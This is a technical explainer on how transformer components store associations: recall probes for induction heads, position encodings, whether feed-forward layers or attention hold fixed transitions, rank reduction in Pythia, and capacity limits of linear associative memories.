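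Bietti and colleagues saw the effect when they plotted the score of every input-candidate pair after training. The correct pairs stood out in all three attention matrices, but in $W_K^2$ they were weaker for capital letters than for lowercase ones. Capitals are rarer in the text, and the generator picks them less often as triggers. In $W_O^2$ the correct pairs were about equally strong, as one would expect when output tokens are drawn uniformly.

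For random triggers, the two effects of rarity multiply. With three triggers and 256 tokens, a character that makes up 5% of the text is a trigger in about 14% of sequences and recurs there about 12 times after its first occurrence. That gives about 1.7 predictions per sequence that depend on its pair in $W_K^2$. A character that makes up 0.1% is a trigger in about 0.3% of sequences and usually doesn't recur in them, which gives about 0.00009 predictions per sequence. The first character is 50 times as common as the second and has nearly 20,000 times as much effect on the loss on output tokens, but each contributes 1/65 to recall.

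If $W_K^2$ failed on all 26 capitals and got every other character right, its recall would be only 60%, though the loss might hardly change. The capitals in the actual experiment had weaker memories, not necessarily wrong ones, and a weak pair can still pass the probe. To connect recall more closely with the loss, a tester could also report a weighted version,

$$R_w(W) = \sum_{(i,j) \in M} w_i\, \mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_{j'}\, v_{j'}^\top W u_i = j\Big\}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

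where $w_i$ is the share of predictions that depend on pair $i$.

Which version is more useful depends on the test data. Training on Shakespeare-like outputs gives $W_O^2$ few examples of characters that rarely follow other characters, and equal weights penalise it heavily for this. The penalty is too harsh if the test outputs have the same distribution as the training outputs, but appropriate if they are uniform, since every character is then equally likely to be the one to copy.

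## Does the previous-token head work late in a sequence

Recall also gives equal weight to every position in $W_K^1$, the matrix that implements the previous-token head. Bietti and colleagues found that this matrix learns pairs of early positions much faster than pairs of late ones, and that some late pairs were still weaker after training. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* attributes this to the way the model encodes position. According to the paper, a head that learns a separate pair for every position works less well near the end of the sequence, while a head that learns a single offset of one step back works equally well everywhere.

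### Absolute and relative positions

The models described so far mostly use absolute position encoding, in which each position $t$ has its own vector $p_t$. No vector stands for "previous", so the head has to learn that position 9 comes before 10, 10 before 11, and so on.

Relative encoding describes the distance between two tokens instead. In the paper's version, when the token at position $t$ looks back at position $s$, the key is $w_E(z_s) + r_{s-t}$. The vector $r_{-1}$ marks the token just before, $r_{-2}$ the one before that, and all these vectors are random and frozen. The query is only the token's embedding, with no position in it. The target memory becomes

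$$W_K^1 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\, r_{-1}^\top$$

which, with random triggers, pairs all 65 characters with the same offset.

### Why late pairs are weaker

The theory for both versions uses the three gradient steps described earlier, on $W_O^2$, then $W_K^2$, then $W_K^1$. With absolute positions, the third step stores the score

$$p_t^\top W_K^1\, p_{t-1} \approx C \cdot \frac{1}{t}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{t}\Big) \cdot P(t_q = t-1)$$

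where $t_q$ is the position of the first trigger and $C$ is the same for all positions. The probability appears because the pair for position $t$ gets its signal from sequences in which the first trigger sits at $t-1$. The factor before it is the slope of the softmax when attention is uniform over $t$ positions. With 200 positions to choose from, a small increase in one score moves very little attention.

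Suppose the first trigger is equally likely to appear just before position 10 and just before position 200. The factor is 0.09 at position 10 and 0.005 at position 200, so the later score is about 18 times weaker. The correct position's lead over the other positions is proportional to $1/t$, so it is 20 times smaller at position 200. If the step is large enough to give the previous token half of the attention at position 10, the lead there is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The lead at position 200 is then 0.11, and the previous token gets 0.56% of the attention, compared with 0.50% if attention were uniform.

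Assuming that a trigger is equally likely to occur first at any position overstates how often it first occurs late. If characters were independent, one that makes up 1% of the text would be about 7 times as likely to occur first at position 9 as at position 199. For a character that makes up 5%, the ratio is about 17,000. Triggers recur in the training data, and their later occurrences also provide some signal, so the real imbalance is probably smaller. But a pair stored for position 200 can only help with predictions from that position onwards, near the end of the sequence.

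With relative positions, the same step gives every token $v$ the score

$$w_E(v)^\top W_K^1\, r_{-1} \approx C' \sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{P(t_q = t-1)}{t}$$

if we leave out smaller terms. The sum collects signal from all positions, and the result no longer depends on $t$. A trigger near the start of a training sequence therefore improves the head at position 200 as much as at position 10. The two formulas do not show which version stores its pairs more strongly overall, because $C$ and $C'$ differ.

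### From a weak pair to a wrong one

The formula for absolute positions does not by itself predict low recall, because the correct position still has a small lead at position 200. Recall depends on the ranking of the scores, not their scale, so the probe fails only if another position scores higher than the correct one.

Overlaps between the random position vectors are enough to cause this. Suppose $d = 256$, as in the paper's experiment, and the pair for each position $t$ has strength $1/t$. Looking up position 200 gives position 199 a score of 0.005. But $p_{200}$ and $p_{10}$ typically overlap by about 1/16, so the pair stored for position 10 raises or lowers the score of position 9 by about 0.006. The pairs for earlier positions interfere more. Masking later positions would not help, since the interference comes from earlier ones.

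In the relative version, every token has the same partner, so interference between tokens mainly changes how strongly the head attends to $r_{-1}$ and seldom changes which offset it attends to most.

### Recall by position

Because the target memories differ, the paper scores them with different formulas. With the query on the left, as in the attention score, they are

$$R_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_{t'}\; p_t^\top W_K^1\, p_{t'} = t-1\Big\}$$

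$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{k \in Q} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_{i}\; w_E(k)^\top W_K^1\, r_i = -1\Big\}$$

(The paper divides the first sum by $T$, so a perfect matrix would score 255/256.)

Both versions used almost the same training data and settings as the freezing experiment, including sequences of 256 characters. With relative positions, $W_K^1$ stored over 90% of its associations, but with absolute positions it missed most of those between positions 128 and 256. Unfamiliar length cannot explain the missing associations, because the training sequences were just as long.

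A model with absolute positions might still learn the late pairs with more training, though probably slowly. Once it copies well from early occurrences, its loss is already low, and little gradient remains for improving the late pairs.

The recall score $R_{\text{rel}}$ counts tokens, while $R_{\text{abs}}$ counts positions. All 65 tokens have the same right answer, so a matrix that preferred $r_{-1}$ for any input would score 100% on $R_{\text{rel}}$, whereas each position has its own right answer. If the relative version misses a token, that token fails to look back wherever it occurs, but if the absolute version misses a position, every token at that position fails to look back. A score of 90% on one and 50% on the other therefore doesn't mean that the first head attends correctly 1.8 times as often.

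A single average would also have hidden where the absolute version fails. Suppose one head recalls every pair up to position 128 but only 20% of the later ones, while another misses 40% of its pairs at random positions. Both score about 60%, but the first copies reliably from any trigger that appears early and usually fails if the trigger first appears late. The second may miss a trigger's first occurrence anywhere in the sequence, but it has a fair chance of recalling the next one.

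### Triggers that first appear late

In another of the paper's experiments, both versions were trained on sequences of 128 characters and tested on sequences of up to 256. Accuracy is again measured only on repeated output tokens.

| | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy up to position 128 | 82.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy up to position 256 | 79.3% | 89.7% |
| First-layer score up to position 128 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
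| First-layer score up to position 256 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The paper describes the first-layer score as memory recall in one place and as an attention score in another, so its meaning is unclear. With absolute positions, this score falls by almost two thirds, but accuracy falls by only 3.5 percentage points, partly because the longer range includes the first 128 positions. If both halves contained the same number of counted tokens, accuracy in the second half alone would be about 76% with absolute positions and 92% with relative ones.

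Even 76% is high for a model whose first layer was never trained on those positions. The figure can be this high because copying requires only one earlier occurrence of the trigger, and the first occurrence is usually in the first half of the sequence.

If the trigger first appears after position 128, the previous-token head does not attach its tag to the output token, so the second layer has nothing to match. The model cannot copy the output token even if $W_K^2$ and $W_O^2$ have perfect recall.

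The paper calls such a sequence contrived but possible, and it is rare for common triggers. If we again treat characters as independent, one that makes up 5% of the text is missing from the first 128 positions in only 0.14% of sequences, but one that makes up 1% is missing in 28%. In about 10% of sequences, the 1% character is missing from the first half and occurs at least twice in the second, so the model should be able to copy its successor but probably fails to.

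### Tokens the model has not seen

According to the paper, absolute positions have an advantage in one case, when a sequence contains tokens from outside the training distribution. Only the absolute version can then attend to the previous token effectively. This follows from the target memories. In the relative version, the query is the token's embedding. A new token has no entry in $W_K^1$, so its scores are small and random and its attention spreads almost evenly. In the absolute version, the query also contains a position vector, which works for any token.

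This advantage is limited to the first layer. If the new token is a trigger, $W_K^2$ has no entry that matches it with its tag. If it is an output token, $W_O^2$ has no entry that turns it into a prediction. The induction head as a whole fails in both versions.

### Tests with rotary encoding

Many current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), another relative scheme. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the dot product, so the score of a key $k$ at position $s$ for a query $q$ at position $t$ is

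$$q^\top R_{s-t}\, k$$

where the rotation $R_{s-t}$ depends only on the distance.

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a single attention head to output the token just before the last one. Training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens, and test sequences had up to 48. With rotary encoding, accuracy fell gradually from 100% at length 12 to 83% at length 48. With learned absolute positions, accuracy was 100% up to length 16 and about 7% at longer lengths, where chance was 5%. Position vectors beyond 16 had received no gradient, and changing the weight decay or rescaling the positions at test time did not help.

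The absolute version showed no weakness at late positions within the training range. Here every prediction depended on the end of the sequence, so the late positions received plenty of training signal. This fits the explanation that late pairs stay weak when predictions in training rarely depend on them, although 16 tokens is very short.

The rotary head gave its highest average attention to the correct offset in every run and at every length, so a probe that checks only the top candidate would have scored it at 100% even as accuracy fell. Accuracy fell because every additional token takes a little attention away from the right one. The right token's share drops from about 0.94 at length 12 to 0.54 at length 48 on the curve that Singh, Mishra and Raut fitted. The same can happen to the relative version with fixed random vectors, because the number of competing tokens grows with position while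 the score for the previous token stays the same.

A different relative scheme, ALiBi, largely avoids this by subtracting a penalty that grows with distance, which limits the total weight on far tokens. It reached about 97% at length 48. However, it scored only 11 to 13% at copying the token two positions back, because its fixed preference for near tokens cannot single out a more distant one.

The rotary experiment also shows that a probe can give the wrong result because of the input vectors chosen for it. Most of the strength of the queries and keys lay in a direction that all tokens shared, which lets a head attend more to one offset whatever the tokens are. This shared part alone produced the correct offset when the target was two or three positions back. When the target was the previous token, however, the shared part favored the current position, and the token-specific parts corrected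 the error. A probe that used only the average query and key would have counted a working previous-token head as a failure.

Large pre-trained models contain heads of this kind too. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three models with rotary encoding and 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each. For distances below five, all three models had heads whose average attention to the token that distance back was at least 0.1. The queries or keys in these heads were nearly identical across tokens, so position largely determined where they attended.

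The pattern persisted when Cheng and colleagues replaced the text with random tokens, and most of the heads kept more than half of their usual score. These heads evidently do not need meaningful text. But the random tokens came from the models' vocabulary, so the result does not contradict the exception for unseen tokens.

Their score is an average over all positions, so it cannot show whether a head weakens late in the prompt. A head could reach 0.1 by giving the previous token 60% of its attention over the first 1,000 positions and none over the remaining 5,000. Reporting the score separately for early and late positions would reveal such a drop.

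## Is a fixed transition stored in attention or in the feed-forward layer

Bietti and colleagues designed their simplified model so that $W_F$ was the natural place to store global bigrams. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied whether the same division between feed-forward layers and attention develops when several parts of a model could learn a fixed transition. They found that feed-forward layers tend to learn transitions that depend only on the last token, while attention learns to use the context. To show this, they probed one layer and ablated the same layer.

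### A trigger with two possible successors

The noisy in-context recall task uses one fixed trigger $q$. As before, each sequence has its own output token $\bar y$, drawn uniformly from the 65 characters. The token after the trigger is $\bar y$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and a noise token $\nu$ with probability $\alpha$, where $\nu$ is a 66th token that is the same in all sequences. The main experiment uses $\alpha = 0.5$. Every sequence has 256 tokens and ends with the trigger, and the loss includes only the prediction of the token after this final trigger.

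The noise token is like the word "the", which can follow "John gave a book to" in almost any text, while $\bar y$ is more like "Mary", which is a good prediction only if Mary has already appeared. A perfect model gives each token a probability of 0.5, so its loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

The transformer has $d = 256$ and two attention layers, each followed by a feed-forward layer. Each feed-forward layer consists of two weight matrices with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The embeddings are random and frozen, but everything else trains together, so the fixed transition could end up in either feed-forward layer, $F_1$ or $F_2$, or in the attention layers' value matrices. Within about five training steps, the model assigned the noise token a probability close to 1. It took longer to learn to copy $\bar y$, and the noise token's probability then settled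 near 0.5.

### The margin probe

To test whether $F_2$ stores the transition, Chen and colleagues fed it the trigger's embedding alone and subtracted the best rival's score from the noise token's:

$$m(q) = w_U(\nu)^\top F_2\big(w_E(q)\big) - \max_{k \le N}\, w_U(k)^\top F_2\big(w_E(q)\big)$$

The margin rose in the first steps of training, when the model was also learning to predict the noise token.

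A recall score for the same pair would keep only the sign of $m(q)$, but the size is also useful because we can compare it with the margin that the best prediction requires. Before the model can copy, its best prediction gives the noise token a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among 65 characters, which requires a margin of $\ln 65$, or about 4.2. With a margin of 0.01, recall would already be 100%, but the noise token would get a probability of only about 1.5%.

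The margin in this experiment is limited evidence of how $F_2$ behaves in the running model, where its input also contains a position vector, the first layer's output and whatever the second attention layer has copied. A linear memory would process each part separately, but a ReLU lets them interact, so $F_2$ may respond differently to the trigger's embedding alone than to the full input.

The other limitation is that when Chen and colleagues tested every input character, the noise token scored highly for all of them. $F_2$ had therefore learned to favour the noise token in general, not specifically after the trigger. The loss does not penalise this because the last token is always the trigger. A tester who wants evidence of a stored transition should compare $m(q)$ with the margins for other characters.

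### Removing the same layer

For the ablation, Chen and colleagues removed $F_2$ from the trained model and tested it on sequences without noise. The full model still gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5. Without $F_2$, the model predicted the correct token with a probability of about 0.98. The full model was able to copy, but the output of $F_2$ competed with this ability, much as $W_F$ competes with $W_O^2$ in the simplified model.

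*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) distinguishes the parts of a model that are necessary for a behaviour from those that are sufficient for it. An ablation tests whether a part is necessary. If a part carries out only one step of a longer computation, removing it stops the behaviour even though it could not produce the behaviour alone. A part may also be sufficient but unnecessary because another part does the same job.

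The margin probe and the ablation each address an explanation that the other leaves open. The ablation alone can't rule out that $F_2$ only amplified a noise signal that started in $F_1$. The probe makes this less likely, since $F_2$ favours the noise token even when its input contains nothing from $F_1$. A value matrix might still have held a second copy of the association, which the probe alone can't rule out. But with a strong second copy, the model would still have predicted the noise token after the removal of $F_2$, and it gave that token a probability of at most about 2%.

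Removing $F_1$ instead made the model predict the noise token with high probability. The removal likely changed the vectors that the second attention layer needs to find $\bar y$. This ablation could mislead by suggesting that $F_1$ had stored the correct tokens, which is impossible because the correct token changes with every sequence.

### Attention avoids the noise token

The attention maps also support the division of labour. In the trained model, the second layer attended to positions where $\bar y$ followed the trigger and avoided positions where the noise token followed it. Chen and colleagues also trained a model first without noise, and it attended to every token that followed a trigger. After further training with noise, it too avoided the noise token.

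They explain the change with a modified target memory for the second layer's key-query matrix. In the notation used so far, with $\Phi_1 w_E(q)$ for the tag "comes after $q$", it is

$$W_K^2 \approx w_E(q)\,\big(\Phi_1 w_E(q) - c\, w_E(\nu)\big)^\top, \qquad c > 0$$

The first term is the usual induction pair. The second lowers the attention score of any position that holds the noise token. A recall probe with only tags as candidates would give 100% with or without the second term, so it would miss this effect, which is visible in the attention maps.

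A probe of the second layer's value matrix is consistent with this. Each ordinary character had a high score for predicting itself, but the noise token did not.

### Why the feed-forward layer learns the transition first

For a theoretical explanation, Chen and colleagues analysed a model with one attention layer and a linear feed-forward matrix $W_F$. The embeddings are orthonormal, and each token's vector already includes a tag for the previous token. The trained matrices start at zero, and the characters are uniformly random apart from the trigger's successors. The argument has four steps:

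1. At the start, every token has a probability of $1/(N+1)$. The noise token is the right answer in a fraction $\alpha$ of the sequences, so its average prediction error is close to $\alpha$.
2. The input to $W_F$ always contains the trigger's embedding, because the trigger is always the last token. All examples therefore strengthen the same pair, and a step of size $\eta$ raises the noise token's score by about $\eta\alpha$.
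3. The value matrix $W_V$ receives a uniform average over the sequence, in which each character has a weight of only about $1/N$. The same error raises the noise token's score through $W_V$ by about $\eta\alpha/N$. With $\eta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $N = 65$, this is 0.008, compared with 0.5 through $W_F$.
4. As $W_F$ raises the noise token's probability $p$ towards $\alpha$, the error $\alpha - p$ shrinks. The gradient that would teach $W_V$ the noise association depends on the same error, so $W_V$ has little reason to learn it.

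Chen and colleagues most emphasize another difference, the noise in the gradients. They prove that $W_F$ can reliably learn the association from a number of sequences that grows only logarithmically with $N$. Their guarantee for $W_V$ requires a number of sequences at least proportional to $N$ and a learning rate about $N$ times larger.

These guarantees are upper limits on the sampling error, so they do not prove that $W_V$ requires so many sequences. The variances in the proof suggest a smaller difference between $W_F$ and $W_V$. For a single sequence, the standard deviation of the relevant entry in the gradient of $W_F$ equals its mean when $\alpha = 0.5$. For a typical character's entry in the gradient of $W_V$, it is about 1.2 times the mean when $N = 65$ and the sequence has 256 tokens. The requirement proportional to $N$ comes from a term that allows for extreme sequences, such as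 one made up almost entirely of a single character. The weaker signal in step 3 and the shrinking error in step 4 may therefore explain more than the sampling noise does.

The key-query matrix is learned last, with updates that shrink as $1/N^2$. By then $W_V$ copies ordinary characters better than it copies the noise token, so attending to the noise token helps less. In one version of the derivation, this happens because the noise token is rarer in the sequences than an ordinary character, by a factor of $\alpha$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the same derivation would give the opposite result if the noise token were more common. This weakens the analogy with English, where "the" is among the most common words.

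### When there is no feed-forward layer

Attention can store the fixed transition too. A model without feed-forward layers still has to predict the noise token half the time, so its value matrices have to store the association.

Chen and colleagues analysed this case with a single associative memory $W$. Its input is the embedding $e_i$ of the correct character, and the right output is $u_i$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and $u_\nu$ with probability $\alpha$. For two characters and orthonormal embeddings, training from zero always gives a matrix of the form

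$$W = \beta_1\,(u_1 - u_2)(e_1 - e_2)^\top + \beta_2\,(u_1 + u_2 - 2u_\nu)(e_1 + e_2)^\top$$

The first term distinguishes the two characters, while the second treats them identically and sets the score of the noise token. The second term is a single outer product, so the noise association occupies a rank-one subspace.

This makes it possible to remove the noise without removing the whole matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products,

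$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

where the $a_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length one, and so are the $b_i$. The weights $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. Rank reduction keeps the terms with the largest singular values and drops the others. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced a version for language models called LASER, in which the experimenter chooses one type of matrix, one layer and the fraction $\rho$ of the maximum rank to keep.

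With two characters and $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4, the first term of $W$ ends up with the larger singular value. Chen and colleagues proved that the full matrix eventually predicts the noise token with probability $\alpha$, while this probability falls towards zero for the rank-one version, even though training used only noisy data.

However, the noise term does not always have the smallest singular value. Repeating the calculation for $N$ characters suggests that, after long training, its singular value is about $(N-1)/\sqrt{N+1}$ times each of the others. This ratio is 0.58 for two characters and 7.9 for 65, so with 65 characters, ordinary rank reduction would keep the noise and discard the copying pairs. Chen and colleagues also warn that the order of the singular values depends on $\alpha$ and the number of characters.

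The location of the noise association in their two-layer transformers also depended on the architecture:

| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | Removing the second gives the correct token; removing the first gives mostly noise |
| ReLU | Linear | Removing either one helps, and removing the first helps more |
| Linear | ReLU | Removing the second helps; removing the first increases noise predictions |
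| None | None | Keeping 5% of the rank of the first attention layer's output matrix helps slightly; keeping 1% ruins the model |

In the second row, removing $F_1$ gave the lower test loss. Probing only $F_2$, the obvious layer to test, would have missed this.

Training therefore tends to produce this division of labour, but attention can store fixed transitions too. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that a one-layer transformer can store a whole set of facts in either its value matrices or its feed-forward layer, as long as that part has enough parameters. In an experiment with 32 subjects and 32 relations, models with fewer feed-forward parameters and more attention parameters still reached an accuracy near 1. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that trained embeddings can also hold the facts,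 but the embeddings in the noisy-recall task are frozen, so they cannot do so there.

Feed-forward layers may still be the more efficient place to store fixed transitions. When Chen and colleagues trained models of equal total size on global bigrams for 100 steps, those with a larger share of feed-forward parameters reached a lower loss.

### Rank reduction in Pythia

Sharma and colleagues had already found that rank reduction can improve a language model's answers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reducing a single layer raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1%. The largest gains came from late feed-forward layers. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose only slightly, from 4.8 to at most 5.0. When they kept only the components that LASER removes, the model tended to produce common words such as "of", or wrong answers of the right type.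 Sharma and colleagues made no claim about where facts are stored, but Chen and colleagues took the common words as a sign that the late feed-forward layers held fixed transitions.

They tested this idea on Pythia models, including one with 1 billion parameters and 16 layers. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", they reduced the input matrix of the last feed-forward layer to 1.25% of its maximum rank. The probabilities of the five most likely next words changed as follows:

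| | "the" | "Spain" | "a" | "southern" | "northern" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.499 | 0.079 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| After rank reduction | 0.027 | 0.300 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.046 |

The full model also linked Madrid to Spain, but it continued the prompt with "the north of Spain" and so named the country a few words later. Rank reduction mainly removed a preference for words that often follow "in", which made more specific words more likely.

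As in the synthetic task, Pythia began to predict "the" with high probability early, after about 10 training steps, and learned the specific answers much later. Chen and colleagues also used 100 sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Pythia began to prefer the correct name after about 2,000 steps. At step 14,000, rank reduction raised the probability of the correct name from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the". For the Madrid prompt, it raised the probability ratio of "Spain" to "the" from 0.16 to 11.3.

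These results are weaker evidence about storage than the synthetic experiment. Chen and colleagues searched for the layer and rank that worked best on each task, which probably makes the effect look larger than for a layer chosen in advance. Rank reduction is also a form of ablation, and there was no matching margin probe for the reduced layer. In the last layer, the vector at "in" already contains information from the whole prompt, so the word's embedding alone would be a poor test input.

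The benefit also depends on the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rank reduction raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt included one worked example. With eight examples, rank reduction lowered Phi-3's accuracy slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 2.2 points. Longer prompts may already steer a model away from generic continuations, leaving rank reduction with less to improve.

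To find the bigrams themselves, Chang and Bergen froze a trained model and learned a mask that set most of its weights to zero, so that the rest would imitate a bigram model. In Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings was enough to reach a correlation of 0.959 with a bigram model's token-by-token loss. In another mask for the same model, 82.1% of the parameters kept were in feed-forward layers, with the largest concentration in the first one. Removing the parameters that such a mask keeps severely damaged the model's predictions.

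With standard proportions, feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters outside the embeddings, so the figure of 82.1% should be compared with the 67% or so that a random selection would contain. The concentration in the first layer is stronger evidence, but training the mask can itself produce part of this pattern. Chang and Bergen found the same concentration in a model with random weights, although its correlation with the bigram model was lower.

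### Whole sequences

A bigram depends on one token, but a feed-forward layer might also store what follows a longer context if attention supplies a summary of it. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found evidence for this in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained transformers to memorise 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. The model can't predict these bits from general patterns, and a single bit gives almost no information about the next, so the model has to recognise the sequence.

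In their main test, they trained one-layer models on one set of sequences and then on a completely new set. By then, the models had forgotten the first set. They then restored the old feed-forward weights and kept the new attention weights. The hybrid predicted the first set better than chance, so the old feed-forward weights still held information about that set and could use the new attention's output.

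Attention may still hold information specific to a sequence despite the swap result, because the new attention weights developed from the old ones and may have kept traces of the first set. The opposite hybrid, with old attention and new feed-forward weights, would be a useful control.

To examine what attention contributes, Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences a model was reading. Accuracy from the attention output exceeded 80% early in the model's training and kept improving, while accuracy from the feed-forward output levelled off well below 50% and later declined. They also froze the attention weights at many points in training and let only the feed-forward layer learn new sequences. The layer learned them better when the classifiers could separate the attention outputs more easily. Models whose attention weights stayed at zero failed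 to learn the training sequences at all.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention conveys which sequence the model is reading and the feed-forward layer stores its continuation. Because the data are random, the model has to recall the continuation rather than guess it. The results therefore don't show how this division works in ordinary language, where a model can combine memory with general patterns.

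Results on memorised text in Pythia seem to conflict with this conclusion. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured how closely the update from a passage matched the direction that would lower the loss on that passage. For memorised passages, the match was strongest in the feed-forward layers. But setting the most influential parameters outside the embeddings to zero stopped the model from reproducing the passages, and most of those parameters were in attention layers. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, intervening on a single attention head was enough to stop the model from reproducing them.

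The two findings are compatible if the head supplies information that the feed-forward layers need to find the right continuation. Removing the head would then stop recall even if those layers still stored the continuation. The ablations by Eichin and colleagues cannot distinguish this explanation from storage in the head. A swap like the one in the binary-sequence experiment could help. For example, researchers could replace the head with one from a model that had learned different passages and test whether recall returned.

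## Why a low score does not prove that nothing is stored

A recall score near chance may mean that a matrix stores none of the pairs in its target memory. But the matrix may also hold so many pairs that the right partners keep losing to rivals, or it may hold the information in a form that the readout cannot pick up. (The target memory can also go out of date, as it may for $W_O^2$ once $W_F$ processes its output.)

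### How many pairs fit into one matrix

Each pair in an associative memory adds a little noise to the scores of all the others, so a matrix of fixed size cannot recall an unlimited number. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the limit for random embeddings and one-to-one pairs. As $p$ and $d$ grow, some $d \times d$ matrix recalls all $p$ pairs if

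$$\frac{p \ln p}{d^2} < \frac{1}{2}$$

and no matrix does if this ratio, the load, is above one half.

A counting argument explains the form of the limit. A matrix chosen without regard to the pairs ranks a given partner first with probability $1/p$. If the pairs were independent, the matrix would get all $p$ right with probability $(1/p)^p = e^{-p \ln p}$. Training can adjust $d^2$ entries, so the limit should be where $p \ln p$ is of the same order as $d^2$.

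The exact constant is harder to find because all inputs share the same outputs, so the conditions for different pairs are correlated. Giorlandino and colleagues analysed a "decoupled" version in which each input has its own independent set of competing outputs. They obtained the constant with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. When they trained matrices on both versions, the accuracy at every load and the distributions of singular values and scores were nearly the same.

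Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved the limit for the original problem. Their argument that no matrix can do better starts from the fact that a matrix $W$ with perfect recall satisfies

$$(v_i - v_j)^\top W u_i > 0$$

for every input $u_i$, its partner $v_i$ and every rival $v_j$. Suppose that some positive multiples of the matrices $(v_i - v_j)\,u_i^\top$ add up to zero. Multiplying the inequalities by the same numbers and adding them then gives $0 > 0$, so no such $W$ can exist. Barnfield and colleagues showed that above the limit, such multiples exist with a probability that approaches one as the matrix grows.

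For the 128 dimensions that Bietti and colleagues mostly used, the limits work out as follows:

| Matrix | Maximum load | Pairs at $d = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, full rank | 0.5 | About 1,160 |
| Best possible, a quarter of full rank | 0.31 | About 765 |
| Sum of outer products with equal weights | 0.125 | About 350 |

A $128 \times 128$ matrix with a quarter of full rank can be written as the product of a $128 \times 32$ matrix and a $32 \times 128$ one. For such matrices, Giorlandino and colleagues proved that the original problem allows at least as many pairs as the formula gives. Their proof that no more pairs are possible covers only the decoupled version.

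The 65 pairs that $W_O^2$ should store amount to a load of 0.017, so lack of room can't explain why its recall stayed below about 70% when Bietti and colleagues trained all layers together. Lack of room is also unlikely to explain the missing late pairs in the previous-token head of *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*. With 255 pairs and 256 dimensions, the load was about 0.02, though the formula applies only roughly here because the same position vectors serve as inputs and outputs. The late pairs were missing because they were much weaker than the early ones.

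### How far the formula carries

The limit is exact only for infinitely large matrices, and at realistic sizes trained matrices hold more than it predicts. The formula assumes that the highest of $p$ random competing scores is $\sqrt{2 \ln p}$ standard deviations above average. For 1,160 pairs that is 3.76, but the highest of 1,159 normally distributed scores is typically only about 3.24. The gap shrinks very slowly as $p$ grows.

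Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction, which puts the limit at

$$d^2 \approx p\,(2 \ln p - 3 \ln \ln p)$$

or about 1,800 pairs for $d = 128$. In their simulations, the best-fitting coefficient was −2.97 instead of −3. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with 24 to 512 dimensions and extrapolated the largest load without errors to infinite size, which gave $0.50 \pm 0.01$.

The formula also depends on the pairs being one-to-one. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* shows that a plain sum of outer products can store $d^2$ pairs up to logarithmic factors, but notes that the capacity may fall to the order of $d$ if several inputs share an output. With only two outputs, for instance, the matrix has to separate the inputs into two groups with a single linear boundary. If the inputs and their groups are random, this usually becomes impossible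 once there are more than about twice as many inputs as dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the dimension needs to grow only logarithmically if a model can also learn its embeddings. The figure of 1,160 is therefore not an upper limit for models whose embeddings adapt to the facts they have to store.

### Trained memories can sit close to failure

In a plain sum of outer products, a correct partner scores 1 on average and a wrong one scores 0. Noise from the other pairs gives both scores a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p}/d$, or 0.15 for 350 pairs in 128 dimensions. The highest-scoring wrong partner typically reaches about 0.5, well below the average correct score. But with 350 pairs, a few correct scores also fall to about 0.5, where a wrong partner can score higher, so the plain sum stops recalling every pair correctly at a quarter of the maximum load.

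Recall doesn't collapse at that point. A rough calculation for 700 pairs in 128 dimensions suggests that a plain sum would still recall about nine in ten. Barnfield and colleagues used this in the other half of their proof. They stored all pairs as a plain sum in most of the coordinates and reserved a small share only to raise the few pairs that failed or nearly failed. This reaches the full capacity in the large-size limit.

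Training avoids the unlucky scores in a different way. Giorlandino and colleagues plotted the scores of trained matrices with 150 dimensions at loads of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. The rivals' scores still followed a normal distribution, as they would in a random matrix, but the correct scores had moved into its far right tail. According to their theory, below capacity the correct scores gather around a single value just above the strongest rival, so little of the matrix's strength goes to pairs that would pass anyway. Past capacity, the correct scores spread out considerably.

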